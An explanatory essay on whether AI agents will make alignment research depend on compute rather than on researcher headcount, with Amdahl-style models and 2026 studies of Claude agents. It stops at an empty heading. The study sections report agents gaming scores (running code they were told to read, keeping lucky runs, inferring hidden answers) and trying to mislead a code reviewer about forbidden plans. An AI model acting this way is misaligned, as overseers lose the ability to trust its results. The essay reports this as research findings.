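# Human bottlenecks in automated alignment research, and whether output will follow headcount or compute

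## What does it mean for alignment research to depend on people or on compute?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do part of it. Researchers at universities, non-profits and government institutes do the rest, along with independent researchers.

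For most of the field's short history, the output of alignment research depended on how many trained people worked on it. AI agents, meaning models that can write and run code, read the results and work for hours with little instruction, now do a good deal of the work, and an organisation can get more agents by buying more computing power ("compute"). If agents can do everything a researcher does, frontier developers will produce most alignment research because they have the most compute. If some of the work still needs people, the number of researchers may continue to limit output, and a university group with good people and a modest budget would keep more of its current role.

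The answer also affects whether safety work can keep pace with AI development. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that AI labour could greatly accelerate work on more powerful systems while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. In that case, he argues, people probably won't have enough time to make those systems safe.

### The stages of a research project

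An alignment project has roughly five stages. A team that wants to know whether a new model lies to its users first has to choose that problem over others, such as flattery. Second, it forms an idea, perhaps that the model will lie when it has a mistake to hide. Third, it builds and runs the experiment, which involves writing the code, inventing a few thousand situations and putting the model through them. Fourth, it interprets the output by reading the transcripts and working out which apparent lies are real. Last, it decides what the result implies for the model's safety. If the model lied in 2% of the test situations, the team has to judge how often it will lie to real users and whether the company should release it.

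Agents have gone furthest in building and running experiments. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's Claude models now write almost all of the research code, which people wrote mostly by hand at the start of 2025. Claude also handles standard procedures mostly by itself, such as collecting a model's outputs, running evaluations and training a model further on example answers. It has taken over most of the transcript reading, which is part of interpreting results. In what Anthropic calls automated auditing, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for instance by staging its imminent shutdown, and a separate model judges the exchange. This is all Anthropic's account of its own work.

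Forming ideas is a more mixed case. Leike reports that Claude has earned a passing grade on his team's research brainstorming interview since Sonnet 3.7. Whether human ideas still add anything seems to depend on the task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which used research agents to create new benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), reports that the people directing the agents still play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) found no gain from starting agents on human-written ideas when they were repairing known faults and an existing test could show whether the repair worked. I expect human ideas to matter less where a score already exists, since an agent can try many ideas and keep those that score well, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

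People still do most of the work of choosing what to research and judging the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch how this division of labour might change. Early on, agents optimise against set measures, generate test environments and monitor outputs, while people set the targets and assemble the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be free of scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Later, agents invent new measures and lines of research and increasingly write the assessments themselves. People then act more like a funding body, evaluating the results of grants and deciding what to fund next.

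The last stage is especially hard in alignment because nobody can safely place a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that seemingly mechanical stages require this sort of judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. So the current division of labour, with agents on the routine stages and people on the judgement, is only approximate.

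Anthropic rates AI involvement in its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. At AL5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, a system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy the solution. None of the measured work had reached that level. The figures come from Anthropic itself and cover all of its AI development, including alignment. Outside checks are difficult. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as *Independent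 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The five stages fit experimental work best. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual alignment research, where experiments and formal proofs can't settle much and researchers have to rely on "just thinking about it". For example, arguing about what it would mean for a system much smarter than its overseers to be honest has almost no build-and-run stage, so it involves little of the work that agents currently do best.

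### How compute becomes research labour

A trained model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each of which takes computation. Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models. An agent is a model run in a loop. It reads the task and writes code, a computer runs the code, and the model reads the output and writes the next step. An hour of running an agent has a price, as an hour of a researcher's time has a wage. With twice the inference compute, an organisation can run twice as many copies of the agent, or the same number for twice as long.

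Agents also need experiment compute, the computing power that a project's training runs and tests use. To find out whether a training method makes models more honest, an agent has to train a model with it, and that takes the same amount of compute whether a person or an agent thought of the method.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude agents for a total of 800 hours on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which according to Anthropic paid for both tokens and model training. The experiments were designed to be cheap, with small models and training runs of less than two hours. On a large model, the experiments could easily cost far more than the agents, and an outside group that could afford the agents might not be able to afford the experiments.

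Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. That many agents running around the clock work about 5 million hours a week, as many as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. An agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's, and most of those agents were presumably not doing alignment research.

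### The compute-share model

Suppose a sector spends an amount of compute C on alignment research. Each agent-hour uses up an amount c, and each agent-hour yields an amount of research q. The sector's output is then q × C / c. To get its share, divide by the output of all sectors together. If q and c are the same for everyone, they cancel, and what remains is the compute-share model:

share of sector i = Cᵢ / (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

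n is the number of sectors. If the frontier developers use nine units of compute on alignment research and everyone else uses one, the developers produce 90% of the research. The formula does not include how many researchers each side employs.

C is hard to observe from outside. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among its proposed public measures. According to Raj, in one sample week in July 2026, safety work received around 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research and development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic called these estimates conservative and added a caution central to the model, that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing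 power.

The formula rests on three assumptions.

- Agents replace people fully. Output has no term for human work, so an organisation with compute and no researchers would do as well as one with both. The 26% figure shows how far even Anthropic was from this in August 2026. In the project of Wen and colleagues, too, people chose the problem and created the scoring rule.

- Compute buys the same labour everywhere. This fails if developers can use stronger models than they sell. Anthropic's staff, for example, had internal access to Claude Mythos Preview before others did, and an outside group spending the same sum at that time would have hired a weaker worker. Organisation matters as well. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents and found that the team whose members started from different research directions improved faster and finished higher.

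- Nothing else is scarce. Twice the compute must mean twice the research, however much an organisation already has. Carlsmith lists several things that could run short instead, among them time, staff, and data, since alignment is a young field with few worked examples and few experts to give feedback. Agents can also get in one another's way. In the team without assigned directions, they soon crowded onto a handful of similar ideas, so that adding more would probably have bought a good deal of repetition.

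Economists call an input binding when its shortage limits output. Adding more of the other inputs then adds little. If every project needs one week of a researcher's time and 100 weeks of agent time, a group with 10 researcher-weeks and 5,000 agent-weeks has enough agent time for 50 projects but only enough human time for 10. It finishes 10, and would still finish 10 if it doubled its agents. The compute-share model in effect assumes that compute is the binding input for everyone.

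Several writers come close to that claim. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that "turns compute into alignment progress" and suggest that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But they restrict their strongest conclusion to outcome-gradable problems, where an agreed score shows automatically whether a solution worked, and they expect the bottleneck to move to designing those scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which AI systems build their own successors and the pace of AI development depends entirely on compute, or on how fast the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. That passage is about AI development in general, and even in that future people still do the oversight and verification.

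The computer scientist Richard Sutton observed in his "Bitter Lesson" that general methods able to exploit growing compute tend to beat methods built on human expertise. *The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay, concludes that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute too. One example is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and a longer debate should leave the judge more confident. This is a claim about which techniques to look for, and a technique that improves with compute can still take people to invent.

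None of these works divides alignment research among sectors. The compute-share model is best taken as a benchmark that shows what the split would be if the three assumptions held, so that one can measure the effect of dropping them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that may provide some of the data needed to test the model. One is the capital share of AI research spending, roughly the part that goes to equipment such as chips rather than to wages. That share should rise if compute is replacing people.

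### The headcount view

The rival view is that output follows the number of researchers. Its simplest version replaces compute with people in the formula, so a sector with 60% of alignment researchers produces 60% of the research. Wen and colleagues hope for automation but start from a similar view. They write that a shortage of human researchers holds alignment back today, and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

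Agents can still be very useful on this view. If they made every researcher in every organisation ten times as productive, total output would rise tenfold but each organisation's share would stay the same. Anthropic describes a future like this, in which people still set directions and judge results, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Rapid growth in alignment research therefore can't show which view is right. It would help to know what happens to output when an organisation doubles its agents but keeps the same staff, or doubles its staff but keeps the same agents.

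One informal poll gives a rough hint of how people and compute substitute for each other. Leike reports that, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, alignment managers would have given up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If 75 to 90 people with the tools matched 100 without them, the tools raised each person's output by 11–33%. This modest estimate rests on a handful of managers' guesses, and later models are considerably stronger.

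Four kinds of remaining human work could keep output tied to headcount:

- Choosing problems takes research taste, which is skill at judging, before the results are in, which problems and experiments are worth doing.
- Judging directions means noticing during a project that an approach has reached a dead end, and deciding where the next agents and experiments should go.
- Checking results is difficult on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
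- Supervising agents uses up oversight capacity, the amount of AI work that the available people can direct, review and correct in a given time.

Leike doubts that taste will be a bottleneck for long, and notes that decisions requiring it take only a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research. But even a small fraction may hold back the rest, because under Amdahl's law the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic says it has already seen one sign of this, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code.

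## How can a small share of human work limit a large amount of AI work?

Suppose a project used to take one researcher 100 days. Agents can now do 90 days' worth of it, and the researcher still needs 10 days to choose the problem and judge the results. If the agents work 100 times as fast as the researcher, their part takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast. Agents a million times as fast as the researcher would save less than one more day, because the 10 human days remain.

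### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is the general form of this calculation. Set the project's original duration to 1. Let p be the fraction that agents take over, and k the number of times faster they do it. People still need 1 − p for their part, and the agents need p/k for theirs. The speed-up S is the old duration divided by the new one:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

For p = 0.9 and k = 100, S = 1/(0.1 + 0.009) = 9.2. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 10 here. The human share, h = 1 − p, is the fraction of a project's time before automation that went to work people must still do.

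| Human share of the work | Agents 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If humans do 10% of the work, making the agents 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 times as fast raises the overall speed-up by only 8%. Halving the human share to 5% and keeping the slower agents raises it by 83%, to 16.8 times.

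The law comes from Amdahl (1967), which argued against building computers from many parallel processors. About 40% of the instructions in typical programs managed data, and the processors apparently couldn't divide that work among themselves. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but very probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size, so overhead alone would limit any machine to between five and seven times the speed of an ordinary one. The paper has no equations, but the formula gives about the same range (a 20% share means a ceiling of 5, and 13% a ceiling of 7.5). Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless the sequential part speeds up by nearly as much. An alignment team following this advice would try to shorten its 10 human days before buying more agents.

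### Thousands of researcher-years in a week

*Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) is an interview from July 2023 with Leike, who was then co-leading a new OpenAI team. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it work out how to align much smarter systems. Leike wanted automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week" in case AI progress suddenly accelerated. He thought this would mean automating 99% or 99.9% of tasks and leaving the rest to people, for 10, 100 or 1,000 times the output.

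The low end of his target, 1,000 years of work a week, is 52,000 times one researcher's output. By Amdahl's law, reaching it would require a human share of no more than 1/52,000, or about 0.002%, even if agents finished their part instantly. People could spend a little over two minutes on a project that used to take a year, or about 2,000 working hours.

Automating 99.9% of the work can raise one person's output at most 1,000 times, far short of the 52,000 times needed to do 1,000 years of work in a week. But the 52,000 figure assumes one person, and OpenAI had a team. If each person's output rises 1,000 times, 52 people together produce 1,000 years of work a week, and each can spend two hours on a project that used to take a year. So Leike's two figures are compatible if the team can divide the human work among its members and the agents are so fast that their part takes almost no time.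 If the agents were only 1,000 times as fast as people, each person's output would rise 500 times, and the team would need 104 people.

### Human work that people can divide, and human work that has to wait its turn

The effect of Amdahl's ceiling depends on whether people can share the remaining work. Suppose the 10 human days consist of reading transcripts. Ten people could each read a tenth of them and finish in a day, or each could take on a separate project. Either way, the ceiling applies to each person, and the organisation's output grows with its headcount. Divisible human work like this supports the view that research output follows the number of researchers.

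Now suppose the 10 days consist of ten decisions, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A second researcher can't make the fifth decision until someone has made the fourth, so hiring doesn't shorten the project. Neither does buying compute, once the agents' part is short. Extra people could still start other projects, so total output might keep growing. Sequential work limits a field most when it needs the result of one particular chain of decisions by a certain date.

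Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, worries about that situation in *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. Research that brings advanced AI two years closer leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it completes all 900 divisible person-years. The sequential work is 10% of the total, the same as the human share in the example above, but here hiring more people would not speed it up.

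Soares made up these figures to illustrate the argument, and says his real view of the field is more complicated. The argument's relevance depends on how much alignment research resembles the 25-year pieces. His historical examples, given in the online discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The discussion is about how alignment researchers might divide such work anyway. Both examples are deep theory, so the worry applies mainly to what Carlsmith calls conceptual alignment research. They also come from a time when only people could do the thinking. A system that can do the sequential steps itself can finish them sooner by thinking faster. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, points out that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a researcher could fit a year of successive insights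 into a few days, which a hundred copies working at human speed could not do.

Even when work can be divided, output doesn't always grow in proportion to headcount, because people may repeat one another. Doubling a company's factories can double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper add little more than one would. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can split the research into different useful tasks and then combine the results. Agents can repeat one another too, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where they crowded onto a few similar ideas.

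### Can agents take on larger projects instead?

Amdahl's formula gives the speedup for a project of fixed size, but an organisation with more agents might use them to do a larger project in the same time.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) made this point about computers. Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. They put the share of the work that had to run sequentially at 0.4–0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200. They measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

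The formula had failed because people with a bigger computer don't usually run the same problem faster. They use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, and let the program run for as long as before. Loading the program takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, so almost all the extra work is work that the processors can share. Let s′ be the fraction of the running time that the parallel machine spends on sequential work, and N the number of processors. A single processor would need s′ for that work and (1 − s′) × N for the rest, so the speed-up is

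N + (1 − N) × s′

This speed-up is linear in s′ and has no ceiling as N grows. The two laws are consistent because Gustafson measures the sequential share on the parallel machine, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out, whereas Amdahl measures it on a single processor. A sequential share of 0.4% on the parallel machine is only about 0.0004% of the time that one processor would need for the enlarged problem. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula gives the same speed-up as Gustafson's, 1,020.

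Applied to research, Gustafson's argument favors whoever has the most compute. In a 40-hour study, people might work for 4 hours and agents for 36. With 100 times as many agents and the same 4 human hours, the team would do about 90 times as much work, whereas Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 9.2. A team testing whether a model lies could test it in 100,000 situations instead of 1,000 and still design the study only once.

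The value of the enlarged study is less clear. Testing a hundred times as many situations makes the random error in the estimated rate of lying ten times smaller, but it doesn't show whether the situations resemble real use. If the team had misunderstood what counts as a lie, it would now have a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The team could run 100 different studies instead, but someone would have to choose and interpret each one, so the human hours would grow along with the agents'. Gustafson's result depends on the sequential part staying about the same size while everything else grows.

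### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang assumes the opposite, that human work grows in step with the task. The starting point is an observation about coding agents: they make people faster, but a task twice as large still takes roughly twice as much of a person's time. To explain it, Liang treats a task as a sequence of E decisions. In a fraction ν of them (the Greek letter nu), the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. Liang calls these decisions novel, and the person has to spell out what to do. People also have to verify the output, correct mistakes and break the task into pieces that agents can handle. If these cost c_v, c_c and c_d per decision on average, then

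human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Correction belongs in the formula because the chance of an error grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person has to check in every 22 steps, so a task twice as long needs twice as many checks.

Better agents reduce the four numbers in the brackets, but effort stays proportional to the size of the task until all four reach zero. The model allows no intermediate case, such as effort that only doubles when the task becomes four times as large. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

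Simulations applied the model to tasks with up to 5,000 decisions. Spelling out a novel decision took one unit of effort, and fixing an error took two. On the largest tasks, people spent 0.38 units per decision when 10% of decisions were novel, 0.84 when 30% were, and 1.99 when 80% were. In the 30% case, a more accurate agent that also caught 80% of its own errors reduced this to 0.36. In another simulation, where the agent guessed the person's wishes correctly 99% of the time, effort fell to 0.06 units per decision, including 0.05 for checking.

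These runs can't test the model, because they only add up its assumptions. The 0.38, for instance, is the sum of 0.10 for specifying, 0.05 for checking and 0.23 for corrections. Liang writes that the linearity is "assumed into the model" and that the simulations don't prove it. The real-world studies that Liang cites in support mostly cover coding tools from early to mid 2025. Liang says "the most important near-term test" is whether the pattern holds for later agents.

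The straight line depends on five assumptions, and Liang considers what would happen if each were false. For two of them, little would change. If novelty is a matter of degree, and the agent gets a typical unfamiliar decision right 70% of the time, people still have to help with the other 30%, so human effort still grows with the task. If people only find out what they want by seeing partial results, as often happens in exploratory research, they have to be involved even more. Liang leaves out AI systems that pursue their own goals, which wouldn't need a person to specify anything.

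The other three could bend or even flatten the line:

- One instruction may settle many decisions. A researcher who asks for every test situation in both a high-stakes and a low-stakes version has made thousands of decisions in one sentence. Liang accepts that this could cut the effort of specifying by a large factor, but expects it to keep growing almost as fast as the task. The paper doesn't derive this.
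- Software may check the output, as it does on outcome-gradable problems. With 30% novel decisions, Liang's formula for this case puts human effort at 0.37 units per decision without automatic checks and 0.08 with complete ones. Somebody still has to specify what they want.
- The agent may learn as it goes. Suppose the chance that it needs help falls to 1 in 2 at the second decision, 1 in 3 at the third, and so on. A task of 5,000 decisions then needs about nine instructions, compared with 500 if the chance stays at 10%. Liang thinks this is the likeliest way for the model to fail, though no system could do it in March 2026, when the paper came out.

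Even if human effort grows in strict proportion to project size, the amount needed per step may matter more than the proportionality. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time needs a check every 223 steps, about a tenth as many checks as at 99%. With two or three more such improvements, any project of realistic size would need very little human effort. Liang agrees that how fast ν shrinks matters more than the scaling law.

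Liang also extends the model to teams, where adding people does not always increase output. Every pair of people has to coordinate, and faster agents give each person more output to fit together with everyone else's. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people. With agents that make each person's output ten times as fast, the fastest team has 18 people and finishes in a little over half the time. Liang chose the size of the coordination burden for illustration, so the exact numbers mean little. But adding people to one project would at some point slow it down, and better agents would make this happen at a smaller team size.

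### How easily can agents make up for scarce people?

So far the human share has been work that only people can do. But extra agent work can sometimes make up for a shortage of human time. A researcher too busy to decide which of two experiments is more promising can let agents run both. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (the Greek letter sigma), which shows how easily one input replaces another. A common way to build it into a formula for output Y is

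Y = [h × H^r + (1 − h) × A^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

H is human labour, A is AI labour, and h is now the weight on human labour. With one unit of each, output is 1.

When σ is below 1, r is negative. A^r then shrinks towards zero as A grows, and in the end only the human term remains. Output can't rise above

H × h^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(h/H + (1 − h)/A). With H = 1 and A = k, this is Amdahl's law. A smaller σ gives a lower ceiling than Amdahl's. σ could be smaller if the extra output took up some of the time the agents saved, for example because people had to read it. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table shows output for one unit of human labour and h = 0.1.

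| σ | 100 units of AI labour | 10,000 units | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 46 | 767 | 10,000 |

Two people can agree that 10% of the work is human and still disagree about how much compute matters, because that also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour. Suppose an organisation has one unit of human labour and 1,000 units of AI labour. If σ is 0.5, doubling its staff raises output from 9.9 to 19.6, while doubling its agents raises output by less than 1%. If σ is 0.8, doubling the staff raises output by 29% and doubling the agents raises it by 51%.

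The gain from automating more of the work also depends on σ. Cutting h from 10% to 5% doubles the ceiling when σ is 0.5 and makes it 16 times as high when σ is 0.8.

In alignment research, σ probably varies from stage to stage. I expect it to be high for coming up with ideas on problems that already have a score, and much lower for judging whether a safety test measures the right thing, since rerunning the test doesn't answer that.

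Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a function of this type to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. Tadepalli objects that simpler models, in which only the total quantity of research labour matters, imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

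In Tadepalli's version, h is the fraction of research tasks that only people can do, and people move to these tasks when AI takes over their other work. Each remaining task gets 1/h times as much human labour, which raises the ceiling by a factor of 1/h from the formula above, to H × h^(−1/(1−σ)). Amdahl's law corresponds to σ close to 0 here instead of 0.5, so an estimate of σ made for one formula can't be used directly in the other.

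Economic models of AI-driven growth mostly use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67, taken from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 and considers anything from 0 to 0.83. With h = 0.1, the central value gives a ceiling of about 370 times the output of people alone, and the full range gives ceilings from 10 to about 760,000 times. Getting near the highest ceiling would take an enormous amount of AI labour, because output in this model never exceeds the combined labour of people and AI. With a high σ, an organisation would therefore run short of compute long before it ran short of people.

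Tadepalli's simulations suggest that learning the true value of σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress keeps accelerating. In those simulations, the human-only share keeps shrinking, and acceleration is more often limited by how quickly AI research labour gets cheaper to run. For a given human share, σ still makes an enormous difference, but the evidence on its value is weak. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates for research compute and research labour range from no substitution to easy substitution.

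## What have AI agents achieved when given alignment problems?

In three studies from 2026, researchers gave AI agents research problems and recorded what people still had to do. In the two from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, the agents scored higher than human researchers who worked on the same problems. In the third, led by researchers at Princeton University, experts rejected both papers that the agents wrote. Anthropic was reporting on its own models, though it has published the code.

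### Teaching a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues chose a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using feedback that contains mistakes. The researchers simulated this with two small open models. The weak one read pairs of chatbot replies and labeled the better reply in each, sometimes wrongly. A student model with about eight times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) then learned from those labels. If the student only copies its teacher, it learns the teacher's mistakes too. A good training method would get the student to use abilities it already has and outperform the teacher.

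The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions. The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 64.6% right has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

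Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Each agent proposed its own ideas, wrote the code, trained models and sent its predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The agents shared their findings on a forum.

The researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. The agents also worked for 800 hours, about seven times what two people work in seven eight-hour days. Still, the agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One of their odder methods, with a PGR of 0.75, checks whether the teacher gave similar examples the same label, judging similarity by the strong model's internal representation of the text. The student then trains only on the half of the data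 that looks most trustworthy.

People did most of their work before the agents started. They chose the problem and the score, wrote the starting code, and built three sets of test questions, on chat, maths and programming. Wen and colleagues say they put substantial effort into making these sets hard to cheat on. In the programming set, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess which were right from difficulty alone. Afterwards they had to understand and verify the agents' methods, which they say took far less time than inventing them would have.

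The precautions only partly worked. On the maths questions, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher. On the programming questions, agents ran the code when they were supposed to judge it by reading. Other agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting values and kept the luckiest, or inferred hidden answers from changes in the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. The team used the chat questions for the main contest because they were the hardest to exploit. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the hacked entries, and that people will have to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

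Even the scores achieved without cheating are probably somewhat too high, since the agents could check their answers against the test questions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on the maths and programming questions. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, about double the researchers' programming score. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at programming.

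The methods did less well outside the lab. The team applied one to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system and its data on which replies people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between replies, and then corrects the labels. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they tried only one simple way of asking the model.

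It isn't quite clear how much this failure counts against the agents' best work. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the method that failed as the agents' most effective one. But the technical report by Wen and colleagues gives its PGR as 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have had a production test.

### Repairing ten known faults

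After studying one open problem, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten familiar ones in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Another version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which reflects that the agents worked only on faults that existing benchmarks already measured.

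For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model that had the fault. They started from a survey of published methods compiled by four other agents. An agent then proposed a way to train the fault out of the model and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor (GPU), and the agents could read one another's results before trying again.

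The score resembled PGR. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closed. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that failed to improve one benchmark would score zero overall.

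For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all the automated audits, which tested for the fault in new situations. As a side effect, the models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check on general ability missed these drops because it could only detect those of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

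#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The study team turned the ideas into working code. On each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

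An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, and one human idea that took all eight hours cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the GPUs. The first study's $22 per agent-hour did include model training, and its agents cost $18,000 in total. At $150 an hour, its two researchers' week would have cost about $17,000, so the agents got a much better result for about the same money.

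The authors don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, for two reasons. First, the researchers couldn't iterate. They submitted a plan through a web form and never saw its score, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and revised their methods. Few research ideas work in their first version, so this was a large handicap for the researchers.

Second, the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Scores contain random error, so the highest one tends to be lucky. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 would on average score about 2.6 standard errors above its true value. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would score only about one standard error above. The authors add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at frontier developers may have more time, resources and incentive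 to develop an idea.

On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. The human version concentrated on questions where the model had given in. The agent's version paired examples identical except for whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to respond to the truth rather than the pressure. Here, at least, the agents' advantage seems to have come from refining a known principle over many attempts. That fits the authors' interpretation that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search through methods on a scale people can't match, and people then refine what the agents find.

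#### Cheating, and a more realistic target

A monitoring system run by Claude searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and flagged 39, or 2.4%, which the researchers excluded. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% covers only what Claude recognised as cheating, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

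The study's last experiment was closer to how a developer would use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to try to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best, which used around 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent's result is a better sign for real use than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4. But the comparison with the released model favours the agent, because it was optimising for the audit that produced these scores and the early version had already had some alignment-related training. The result also covers only those ten faults.

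### Does it help when people suggest where to start?

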